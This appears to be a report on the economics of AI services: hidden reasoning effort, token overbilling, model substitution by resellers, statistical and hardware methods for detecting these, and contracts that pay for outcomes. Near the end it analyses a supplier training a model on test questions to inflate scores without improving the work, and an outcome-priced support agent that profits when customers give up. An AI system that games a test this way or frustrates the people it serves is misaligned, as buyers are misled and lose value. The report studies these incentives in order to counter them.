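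Models also differ so much in how many tokens they use that the price per token is a poor guide to the price of a job. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. A job that takes 3 million tokens at $3 per million would cost $9, while the same job on a model that uses 1.5 million tokens at $5 per million would cost $7.50.

### The Claude Code case

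In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its work had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Period | Anthropic's reason | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Long delays, during which the program seemed frozen | Users found it less intelligent |
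| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned to a session after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper restarts | A bug kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so the model became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | A new model was wordy | Scores on one coding evaluation fell by 3% |

Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that customers who use them directly through its API weren't affected. It had told users about the lower default effort in a message in the program, and they could raise it again, though most didn't. It later called lowering the default the wrong trade-off.

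Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret the episode as a result of economic incentives. They rely on an online discussion in which Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, blamed two changes: the medium default, which also appears in Anthropic's report, and a feature that let the model decide how long to think. They argue that both changes made the model use fewer resources, which raised the provider's profits and which users experienced as worse work. They treat this as preliminary evidence that AI agents, or the companies behind them, behave as if they were maximising payment minus cost.

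The lower default fits what a subscription makes profitable, but it doesn't establish the motive, because a company that cared only about delays could have made the same change. The saving is uncertain because Claude Code subscriptions have usage limits. A customer who always reaches the limit can complete more tasks at medium effort, but the provider does about as much computing as before. The provider saves money only on customers who stay below the limit. The deletion bug probably raised costs, since it forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept ready, and Anthropic believes this made users reach their limits faster. Anthropic restored the higher default within five weeks, which a company trying only to cut costs wouldn't have done unless it feared losing customers.

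The case is better evidence of how little customers could see. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic said it struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests didn't initially reproduce the problems. It needed more than a week to find the cause of the deletion bug. Customers had none of Anthropic's records and could only compare the program's recent work with their memory of earlier work.

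### How common is model substitution?

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one the customer is paying for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes why a provider might do this. It could replace a model with 405 billion weights with one from the same family that has 70 billion, or use a compressed version that needs less memory. It might also redirect requests when the advertised model is busy, without intending to cheat anyone.

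The best measurements concern unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 187 academic papers whose results relied on 17 such resellers. They then tested eight models at each of three of the most popular resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), the answers resembled those of a different model from the one advertised.

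In six of the 11 mismatches, the best match was a smaller or less capable model. For example, two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In two others, the best match was a larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would have no reason to make that switch. The remaining three matched another version from the same family. In a trial with known models, the test wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time, so error alone is unlikely to explain most of the mismatches. But some may be due to careless routing rather than fraud.

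Gemini-2.5-flash from all three resellers passed the test of resemblance to the real model, but its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine why accuracy differed.

The 45.8% figure applies to these three resellers and can't be extended to the other 14 or to official providers. Zhang and colleagues used the official services as the baseline, so their audit couldn't have detected substitution by those services. Commercial gateways, which pass requests on to models run by other companies, fall between resellers and official providers. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found undisclosed substitution at some gateways and charges off by as much as 62.8%.

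Evidence on official providers is much weaker. They have the same opportunity, and the earlier example shows that they would have a financial reason, but neither shows how often they do it. They can also vary the work openly under a single product name. GPT-5, for instance, automatically adjusts how much it reasons about each request, so a customer may get less computation than expected even if the provider makes no false claim about the model.

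### Do reputation and competition restrain providers?

A provider that expects to keep a customer risks losing future profit by cheating. Suppose a provider makes $10 a month from a customer by charging honestly, and overcharging would add $5. If the provider expects the customer to stay for another 20 months, it stands to lose $200 if the customer finds out and leaves. Overcharging for a month is then profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 2.5%. A reseller that plans to close in three months stands to lose only $30, so overcharging is profitable if the chance of discovery is below about 17%.

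This may be one reason to trust official providers more than resellers. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals who didn't clearly disclose their identities, and four had closed by the time the study appeared. An established company has more customers to lose and is easier to sue.

But reputation restrains providers only if customers can discover the problem. When bills for the same job vary twofold, the chance that a customer notices a small overcharge may well be below 2.5%. Artola Velasco and colleagues also point out that large, regulated companies have risked their reputations when customers couldn't check what they were getting, as carmakers did when they falsified emissions data. Customers are more likely to notice a loss of quality than a padded bill, as the Claude Code complaints show. Even then, they may not know the cause.

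Competition can help customers who can judge what they get for their money. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers that each charge 25% more than their costs and a customer who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

| | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | What the customer gains | Provider's profit if chosen |
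|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, less reasoning | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| Provider 1, more reasoning | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| Provider 2, less reasoning | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 |
| Provider 2, more reasoning | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

Provider 1 wins the customer whichever level of reasoning it chooses, so it chooses the higher level and earns 25 cents instead of 6. The extra reasoning costs 75 cents but is worth only 40 cents to the customer, so the provider and customer together lose 35 cents. If the second provider could offer the customer a gain of 60 cents, the first would have to use less reasoning to keep the business. Competition therefore limits the waste only to the extent that the customer's next-best offer is good.

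The researchers also simulated markets using the measured accuracy and token use of 12 open models. In the least efficient market, the combined value to customers and providers could have been 19% higher. The researchers assumed how much customers value accuracy and that every provider earns a 25% margin, so the 19% figure is an illustration rather than an estimate of the waste in the real market.

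Customers in the example know how accurate each provider is and what a job will cost. If customers instead compare only the advertised price per token, competition can make dishonesty more profitable. Artola Velasco and colleagues describe a newcomer that offers the same model at half the usual price per token and reports twice as many tokens. It earns as much per answer as its honest rival and attracts customers looking for a bargain.

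## Can a buyer detect substituted models and false bills?

A customer who suspects a provider of serving a cheaper model can rarely prove it from one answer, because a good model's answer is sometimes no better than a cheap one's. But models differ in how often they use particular words and numbers, and these differences show up over many answers. An auditor can therefore send the provider a batch of requests and compare the answers with what the advertised model would produce.

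In a statistical test for substituted models, the auditor starts by assuming the provider is honest and flags it if its answers would be very unlikely under that assumption. The false-alarm rate is how often the test flags an honest provider, and its power is how often it flags one that substitutes models. With a fixed number of requests, the auditor can reduce false alarms only by giving up power.

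### Why occasional substitution is hard to detect

Suppose a certain kind of answer, a "telltale", makes up 10% of the advertised model's answers and 60% of a cheaper model's. If the provider uses the cheaper model for every request, the share of telltales rises to 60%. If it does so for one request in ten, the share rises only to 15%, which could easily happen by chance in a small sample. The table shows roughly how many requests an auditor needs to have an 80% chance of detecting the substitution, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

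| Requests substituted | Telltales among all answers | Requests needed | Requests needed if the advertised model never produced telltales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 20% | 80 | 13 |
| 10% | 15% | 270 | 27 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 1,000 | 53 |

Halving the share of substituted requests halves the difference the auditor has to detect. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the auditor needs about four times as many requests. If the advertised model never produced telltales, a single one would prove substitution, and halving the share would only double the number of requests needed.

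Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) derive both patterns in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. For a typical pair of commercial models, they could tell honest batches from substituted ones with about 8 requests at 40% substitution and 64 at 5%, which is close to the pattern that needs fewer requests. But an auditor who relies on telltales must first confirm that they are almost absent from the real model's answers. Even after finding none in 1,000 of those answers, the auditor can justify a test of at most 16 requests at a 5% false-alarm rate.

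### What text alone reveals

Cai and colleagues found that most ways of comparing text fail when the substitute is a compressed copy of the advertised model. Earlier research had found that classifiers could distinguish different models about 98% of the time, but they scored about 50%, no better than guessing, when distinguishing a model from its compressed copy. Benchmarks barely helped, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge exam and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. A statistical comparison of answers worked for some larger models when the copy produced every answer. When the copy produced only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

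Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method, IRIS, works by requesting random numbers and strings, because each language model deviates from randomness in its own way. The auditor needs sample answers from a trusted source of the advertised model, but not its weights or probabilities. They tested IRIS on 17 models by mixing real answers from one model into another's. With 80 requests, its average power was as follows:

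| Requests substituted | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that flagged the substitution | 11% | 30% | 67% | 85% | 96% |

These averages cover 218 of the 272 possible pairings. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the two models' answers were too similar, often since the models were closely related. The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%, but for one pairing it was 55.7%. A more cautious calculation cut the 55.7% to 39%, but also lowered the power at 30% substitution from 85% to 78%. If the auditor already has samples from the substitute, IRIS can also estimate the share of substituted requests, typically to within about four percentage points.

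Auditing for complete substitution is cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) spread 250 requests over five questions that asked a model to choose from a short list, such as letters or colours. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs they analysed.

An auditor who has the advertised model's weights can test ordinary answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the model on each returned answer and calculate how surprising it would have found each token. The score for an answer is

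$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it), $H_t$ is the average surprise expected at that point under the model's probabilities, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. A typical answer scores near zero. Honest providers may use a different temperature (the setting that controls how varied a model's word choices are), so the auditor picks the temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one of the four test conditions, more than seven such answers out of 200 led to a flag.

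The next table gives the power of this test with 200 requests for short answers sold as the work of Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 76% | 100% | 100% |

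When 10% of requests were substituted, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test condition. It did worst on long answers from the previous release on its developer's own platform, where it flagged substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in provider charges and took a few minutes of computing.

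Mei and colleagues also audited 26 services they had classed as honest from their documentation and a short check of their settings. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. This is stronger evidence about false alarms than simulated providers could give, although the researchers couldn't inspect what the services were running.

### When honest providers look dishonest

Two honest providers can return different text from the same model because they may use different temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts or hardware. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with settings that should make a model always choose its most likely token. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers of one open model, they could distinguish the two providers in 14 of 15 pairs.

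An auditor can allow for such differences by calibrating the test on many legitimate settings. Mei and colleagues used 16 to 19 in each test condition. When they left out settings that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 26.9%, because that service used such a setting. But accepting more settings as legitimate makes substitution harder to detect. When they calibrated two older tests on the same range of settings, neither detected 10% substitution with 200 requests.

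Whether some differences count as substitution may also depend on what the provider promised. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed compressed copy as a substitution, whereas Mei and colleagues include some compressed copies among the legitimate settings. Their test flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions to every request in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Miao and colleagues note that a text-only test can't show whether a difference comes from another model, an added instruction or a search tool.

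Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false accusations if substitution is rare. Suppose 5 providers out of 100 substitute models, and an audit catches 70% of substituters and wrongly flags 5% of honest providers. On average, it will flag 3.5 dishonest providers and 4.75 honest ones. Repeating the audit removes false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a provider's settings, which will look just as unusual the next time.

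### Checking a token count

A customer who receives the right model's answer may still receive a false token count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* presents a test for this that accumulates evidence one answer at a time. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text. The evidence, $E_i$, is the reported count minus this estimate. The auditor starts with a score of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it after each answer:

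$$M_i = M_{i-1}(1 + \lambda E_i).$$

The score works like the money of a gambler who bets that the provider is overcounting, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the bet. If the provider is honest, $E_i$ averages zero, so the bet is fair and the score doesn't tend to grow. As long as the bets are small enough that the score can't become negative, the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who flags the provider at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if they check the score after every answer. In an ordinary test with a fixed sample size, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first suspicious result would raise the false-alarm rate.

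For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers set $\lambda$ at 0.07. If the provider added exactly two tokens to every count, with no random variation, the score would grow by 14% per answer and pass 20 after 23 answers. With one extra token, it would take 45 answers. Real counts vary, but in the experiments the test flagged simulated dishonest providers within about 70 answers and flagged none of the simulated honest ones in 150 audits for each of three models. Smaller overcharges take longer to detect but cost customers less.

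Anyone can calculate an open model's probabilities, but for a closed model the provider would have to grant access, perhaps because a regulator required it. Customers can save their old bills for the auditor, so a provider that stops overcharging when an audit begins may still be caught. The researchers haven't tried the method on real providers, and it can't check charges for reasoning the provider hides, because it requires the text.

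### Certifying what ran

Hardware attestation lets a customer check the model with a certificate instead of statistical inference. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates the program and its data from outside changes. The hardware certifies which software and weights it loaded, and the customer compares the certificate with a published fingerprint of the advertised model. A compressed copy would have a different fingerprint even if its answers were indistinguishable. Different sampling temperatures wouldn't cause a false alarm, because the comparison doesn't depend on the generated text.

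Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-weight model on one Nvidia H100 chip. Throughput fell by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 2.9% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider operates. The delay before the first token rose by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. These figures come from a small model and may not hold for one spread across many chips.

Attestation requires customers to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and somebody has to publish fingerprints for both the model and the software that runs it. The main obstacle is that only the provider can supply the attestation certificate that would settle whether a model was substituted or a bill was false. Customers can run a text-only audit without the provider's permission, but the audit can only help them decide which providers deserve suspicion.

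### What suppliers disclose voluntarily

A buyer can also ask the seller. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI systems to public agencies. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

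Vendors were most forthcoming about what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of these named a measure but gave no number. None of those that gave results used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare a claim of 90% accuracy in internal tests with a rival's.

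The interviews suggest several reasons. The coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated them as advertising. Others feared that competitors would learn their methods from the registry or through public-records requests. Many were themselves buyers who had built their products on another company's model. They saw only its outputs and couldn't describe its training data because they had never been told about it.

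The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were accurate, and the coalition's own review mainly checks that the forms are complete. The sample is small and includes only vendors who agreed to fill in the form. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation and relying on independent audits, trials and testing to judge quality.

### Which choices remain hidden?

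| Hidden choice | What can reveal it | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Using a clearly different model for many requests | Text-only audit | A trusted source of the advertised model's answers |
| Using a compressed copy or close relative for a few requests | Hardware attestation | The provider's cooperation |
| Overstating the tokens in visible text | Sequential test | The model's probabilities |
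| Overstating the tokens in hidden reasoning | Attestation, if it covers the software that counts them | The provider's cooperation |
| Using poor training data or careless testing | Disclosure | A way to check the supplier's answers |

For closed models, the trusted source is usually the developer's own service. A text-only audit can therefore catch a reseller that substitutes another model, but it can't show that the developer serves the model it advertises. At most, customers can save earlier answers and test whether the developer's service has changed.

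None of these tools shows whether the work was worth paying for. A provider could prove that it ran the advertised model and counted every token correctly even if the model reasoned for much longer than the task required. Attestation could certify the reasoning setting, but the buyer would still have to compare results at different settings to know whether the extra reasoning helped.

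## When does paying for results restore effort

A buyer who can't find out which model did the work can still pay according to its quality. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give the example of an organisation that sends medical records to an AI service to be summarised. The organisation wants the best language model to write each summary, but the service chooses the model and the organisation can't see the choice. If the organisation pays more for better summaries, the service may find the better model worth its cost.

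In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) designed payment rules for a buyer who sees the text but not which of several models the supplier used to generate it. The buyer grades the text and pays according to the grade. The rules also work when the buyer doesn't know what each model costs the supplier to run.

A buyer that doesn't know exactly how much more the good model costs to run may have to offer a larger bonus than necessary. Suppose a good model's summaries pass a quality check 80% of the time and a cheap model's pass 50% of the time. If the good model costs 3 cents more per summary, a 10-cent bonus for passing is enough to cover the difference, because the extra 30% chance of a bonus is worth 3 cents. If the buyer knows only that the difference is between 3 and 6 cents, it needs to offer 20 cents to be safe. It then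 expects to pay 16 cents per summary instead of 8, even if the true difference is 3 cents.

### What a fixed share guarantees

A buyer may not know every way a supplier could do the job. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), Gabriel Carroll studied a buyer that knows one way, suspects there are others, and wants a payment rule that protects it whatever they are. He proved that the buyer gets the highest guaranteed payoff by paying a fixed share of the output's value, like a salesperson's commission.

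Suppose the known method costs the supplier 1 and produces work worth either 2 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 4. If the buyer pays half the value, the supplier expects to receive 2 and keep 1 after costs. It will switch to an unknown method only if it expects to keep at least 1 that way too. Even if that method costs nothing, the supplier's half of the output must then be worth at least 1 on average, and so must the buyer's half.

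A bonus gives weaker protection. If the buyer pays 4 for work worth 6 and nothing otherwise, the supplier still expects to keep 1 from the known method. But it would earn slightly more from a free method that produces work worth 6 just over a quarter of the time and nothing the rest of the time. The buyer would then keep only about 0.5 on average. A bonus of a different size, or one that also rewards work worth 2, would guarantee the buyer at most about 0.54.

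More generally, if the known method costs $c$ and produces an average value of $R$, a buyer who pays a share $\alpha$ keeps at least

$$(1-\alpha)\left(R - \frac{c}{\alpha}\right).$$

The best share is $\sqrt{c/R}$, which is one half in the example. The buyer doesn't control how the supplier produces value and may never find out. The buyer relies on the supplier being able to earn more only by producing more value, or by spending less without reducing that value too much.

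The buyer is guaranteed only 1, although the known method would create a joint value of 3. The guarantee also holds only if the buyer pays a share of the actual value, not of a test score. Dütting and colleagues devote part of their survey to the trade-off between simple contracts like this one and more elaborate contracts that are optimal when the buyer knows more.

### How large does the share have to be?

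In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a fixed-share contract with a supplier that privately chooses a language model and how many tokens the model may use. The buyer sees only how many of its questions the supplier answers correctly, and pays the supplier a fixed share $\alpha$ of the value of that accuracy.

Each model has a ceiling, $M$, on the percentage of questions it can answer correctly. It uses $b$ tokens before it gets anything right, and its accuracy then climbs towards the ceiling at a rate $k$:

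$$q = M\left(1 - e^{-k(x-b)}\right),$$

where $x$ is the total number of tokens. If a token costs $c$, the supplier's profit is $\alpha q - cx$. The supplier keeps adding tokens until its share of the extra accuracy no longer covers their cost. At that point, accuracy is

$$q = M\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right), \quad \text{with } \tau = \frac{c}{Mk}.$$

The buyer keeps $(1-\alpha)q$, which is largest when the supplier's share $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{\tau}$, if the supplier has only one model. Carroll's guarantee has the same form, since in both cases a larger share for the supplier improves the work but leaves the buyer a smaller fraction of its value.

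When a supplier can use either a cheap model or a more accurate one, its profit from each depends on the share it receives. At low shares, it prefers the cheap model. As the share rises, the extra accuracy becomes worth more to the supplier, and it may eventually switch to the better model.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models answering competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The fitted accuracy ceiling is 50% for Llama-3.2-1B and 82% for Llama-3.2-3B. They set the cost of a token at 0.005 for the 1B model and 0.02 for the 3B model, where 1 is the value to the buyer of one percentage point of accuracy. The fitted figures give the following results.

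| Supplier's share | Model it chooses | Accuracy | Supplier's profit | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1B | 43% | 3 | 37 |
| 0.25 | 1B | 46% | 8 | 35 |
| Just under 0.367 | 1B | 47% | 14 | 30 |
| 0.367 | 3B | 70% | 14 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 3B | 74% | 24 | 37 |

If the supplier uses the 1B model, the buyer does best with a share of about 0.14 and keeps 37. The supplier switches to the 3B model at a share of about 0.37, and the buyer then keeps 45. Both sides do better at the higher share. It also comes close to the first-best, because their combined gain is 59 out of a possible 62, compared with 41 at the lower share.

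A buyer who could dictate the model would choose the 3B model, pay a share of only 0.23 and keep 49. But at that share, a supplier free to choose uses the 1B model. The buyer has to pay more than it would like because it can't see which model the supplier uses.

Small experiments with the share could also mislead the buyer. Each increase between 0.14 and 0.367 costs the buyer more than the extra accuracy is worth, so the buyer's payoff falls from 37 to 30 before jumping to 45. A buyer who tried 0.20 and then 0.25 might conclude that paying for results doesn't work.

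Sometimes no share of the output's value will get the supplier to switch to a more capable model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B has a higher ceiling than Llama-3.2-1B on the same problems, 75% against 50%, but it uses nearly 1,000 tokens before it gets anything right. At the assumed costs, the supplier would need more than the whole value of the output to prefer it. The buyer loses nothing, because a supplier that received the whole value would choose the model that was best for the two sides together. If it would still reject the more capable model, that model isn't worth its cost.

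### Can suppliers and buyers find these terms?

Sreenivas and Larson also simulated a supplier that starts without knowing the curves. A learning algorithm received a random share in each of 2,000 rounds, chose a model and a token budget, and saw its profit on 16 questions. For the two Llama models, it learned to switch at a share of 0.409, compared with the predicted 0.367. Across MATH and the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the learned switching point was within about 16% of the prediction in all ten pairings where the theory predicted a switch.

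A simulated buyer then tried 21 shares against the trained supplier over 3,000 rounds. It settled close to the predicted best share, so the dip in its payoff didn't prevent it from getting there. This buyer tried widely spaced shares and always faced the same kind of question, which makes learning easier than in most markets.

The researchers gave the supplier's algorithm mathematical terms from their theory, although a simpler algorithm found similar switching points more slowly. For most pairings, they also set the better model's cost so that a switch would occur. The simulations therefore show that a profit-seeking algorithm can find the switching point, but not how often real prices would produce one.

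The results were less precise when three larger language models were asked to manage the choice for profit, with a record of the previous 20 rounds. All three chose the 3B model more often as the share rose. But they bought fewer tokens than would have been most profitable, and two of them chose the 3B model too often at low shares. A supplier that delegates these decisions to a language model may respond to incentives only approximately.

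### When is it worth inspecting the work?

These results assume that grading is free. If the buyer in the Llama case had to pay a fixed amount to grade each batch, the best share would stay the same, because the grading cost doesn't depend on the share. But the buyer would decline the deal if grading cost more than the 45 it would otherwise keep.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer that can save on grading by checking a cheap signal, such as an answer's length or the results of two quick tests, before deciding whether to pay for a proper inspection. The contract specifies which signals trigger an inspection and what the supplier receives in each case.

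They begin with an example in which inspection consumes the whole gain. Good work costs the supplier 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The first signal looks the same either way, and inspecting the work to learn its true quality costs the buyer 1. To get good work, the buyer has to spend 1 on inspection and pay the supplier 1, which uses up the full value of 2. The buyer would do equally well by accepting worthless work for free, even though good work would create a joint value of 1 before the cost of inspection. If inspection were free, the buyer would keep that entire joint value.

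In more complicated cases, the best contract can be hard to find. Suppose the supplier has many possible shortcuts, and inspection can expose each one only after certain first signals. The buyer wants to inspect after as few of these signals as possible while still being able to expose every shortcut. Saig and colleagues prove that even guaranteeing the buyer some fixed fraction of the best possible payoff is NP-hard.

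An efficient method finds the best contract if the supplier has only a few models to choose from or the evaluations have only a few possible results. The same is true if the two checks are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model. In that case, the best contract needs to pay for only one combination of results.

### What inspection could save

Saig and colleagues calculated such a contract using AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. The supplier could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive inspection was a human judgement of whether it was better than the reference answer. They assumed that an answer judged better was worth $2 to the buyer.

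| Answer | Does the buyer inspect it? | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Long | No | $0.03 |
| Short and better than the reference | Yes | $0.47 |
| Short and no better than the reference | Yes | Nothing |

This contract makes GPT-4o the most profitable choice for the supplier and leaves the buyer with an expected $1.00 per answer. That is 14%, or about 12 cents, more than under the best contract that doesn't specify case by case whether to inspect. The closest alternative pays by length alone, according to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen.

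The calculation treats answer length as a fixed feature of each model. GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, which is partly why length was informative. But a provider could instruct either model to write more or less, and would have a reason to do so if the buyer paid according to length.

In another calculation, the buyer wanted software bugs fixed and could choose among six OpenAI models by setting the payments. It ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. Under the best contract, the buyer ordered more tests after both early tests passed if testing was cheap. At a higher price, it ordered more only after both failed, and at a still higher price it ordered none. A model that fixes 65% of bugs passes both early tests 42% of the time and fails both only 12% of the time, so testing further after failures means paying for far fewer tests.

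### Why rare inspections with huge rewards don't work

A buyer might try to save money by inspecting at random. In the example where inspection costs as much as the whole gain, the buyer could inspect one job in a hundred and pay the supplier 100 if the work is good. The supplier still expects to receive 1 for good work and nothing for bad, so good work remains worthwhile. The average cost of inspection falls from 1 to 0.01, so the buyer keeps 0.99.

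The buyer could do even better by inspecting one job in a million and paying a million. In theory there is no best contract, because the buyer can always inspect less often and promise a larger payment.

In practice, the buyer would need to be able to pay the million. The supplier would almost certainly never receive it, so even a slightly risk-averse supplier would refuse the terms. The buyer would also have a strong reason to cheat, because once it has the work, an inspection can only cost it money, and the supplier may be unable to tell whether the buyer really drew lots.

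Saig and colleagues consider two ways to rule out such contracts. One is to assume that the buyer can't commit to inspecting, so the supplier believes a stated inspection rate only if the buyer has nothing to lose by inspecting. The other is to require that an inspection can lower the supplier's pay but never raise it.

In the example, random checks stop helping if inspection can only lower pay. A buyer who inspected half the jobs would have to pay 2 for every job it didn't find to be bad. Inspection would add an average of 0.5, bringing the total to 2.5, which is more than the work is worth. Saig and colleagues show that random inspection can still save the buyer money in other cases under either restriction, but they don't establish how much.

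### Why the measured result isn't enough

None of these calculations is based on observing how a provider responds to a contract. Sreenivas and Larson used benchmark results and costs they chose themselves. Saig and colleagues roughly estimated what the models cost to run from published prices, and assumed a value for a good answer. Dütting and colleagues cite studies in which paying people for performance significantly affected the quality of their work, but an AI provider has options that a freelance worker doesn't.

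One option is to raise the score without improving the work, which brings back the problem of unmeasured quality. Suppose the supplier in the Llama case could cheaply train the 1B model on the test questions, raising its ceiling on the test from 50% to 80% but leaving its ceiling on the buyer's real questions at 50%. The supplier would then prefer doing this to using the 3B model at both of the shares below.

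| Supplier's share | What the buyer pays | Value of the work | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 10 | 46 | 36 |
| 0.367 | 28 | 48 | 20 |

The larger share was better when the supplier could only choose a model and a token budget. Once the supplier can also manipulate the test, the larger share costs the buyer 18 more and brings almost no improvement. A buyer should therefore be confident in its test before raising the reward for passing it. Questions the supplier has never seen would rule out this form of manipulation, though they cost money to write.

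A customer's freedom to leave can also weaken the incentive. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026), a provider chooses a model at each step of a continuing service, and the customer may stop at any time for its own reasons. If the customer always leaves after the first failure, an ordinary performance contract pays nothing at that point, so a provider that expects this has no reason to pay for a better model. The study therefore looks for contracts that make good work worthwhile whatever the customer's stopping rule.

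### The case for outcome-based prices

Despite these difficulties, Bu and Ma (2026) argue in a position paper that the price of AI agents should depend more on outcomes. As Sreenivas and Larson describe the argument, charging by the token gives providers too little reason to put in effort that customers can't see and sets the provider's interests against the customer's.

Some companies already charge for outcomes in customer support. Zendesk introduced its current prices in April 2026, according to *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*. Its AI agents cost about $2 for each problem they resolve automatically, or about $1.50 for customers who commit to a certain volume. The investment firm Scale Venture Partners reports that Intercom's AI agent, Fin, costs $0.99 for each problem it resolves without passing the customer to a person.

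The two sides have to agree on what counts as resolved and how to prove it, which *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* describes as much harder than naming the outcome. Suppose an AI agent handles 100 enquiries. It answers 60, and in another 15 the customer gives up without asking for a person. If silence counts as a resolution, a company paying $2 per resolution is billed for 75 instead of 60. The provider then earns as much when the agent frustrates a customer into giving up as when it helps them.

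A price for outcomes can also be too low to induce the right amount of effort. Suppose a resolved enquiry saves the company $6 in staff time, and 30 cents of extra computing would raise the chance of resolving it from 60% to 70%. The extra computing is worth 60 cents to the company, but at $2 per resolution it earns the provider only 20 cents. The provider would profit from it only at a price above $3. The Llama case had the same problem, since a share of 0.25 rewarded results but didn't cover the cost of the better model.

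Amazon's 2026 guidance on the economics of AI agents, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite, suggests outcome prices for recruitment too. A company would pay one amount for each candidate successfully screened and another for each successful hire. Paying for screening gives the provider some income before anyone is hired, but it also lets the provider profit by approving more candidates, unless the company can reliably judge whether the screening was successful.

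### The case for usage-based prices

Under outcome pricing, the provider bears the cost of jobs that fail or take longer than expected. These costs can vary widely between jobs. In Bai and colleagues' tests on 500 programming problems, the most expensive problem used about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest, a difference of about $21 at $3 per million tokens. A provider that charged the same for every fix would have reason to turn down problems that looked difficult or give up on them early.

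The risk is smaller when a provider handles many similar jobs. If it charges $1 for each resolved enquiry and has an independent 60% chance of resolving each of 10,000 enquiries, it expects to earn $6,000, and its income will typically vary by only about $50. If it charges $10,000 for a single project with the same chance of success, it earns either $10,000 or nothing. This may help explain why outcome prices appeared early in customer support. Even there, the risks don't average out if many enquiries fail for the same reason, such as errors in the customer's outdated help pages.

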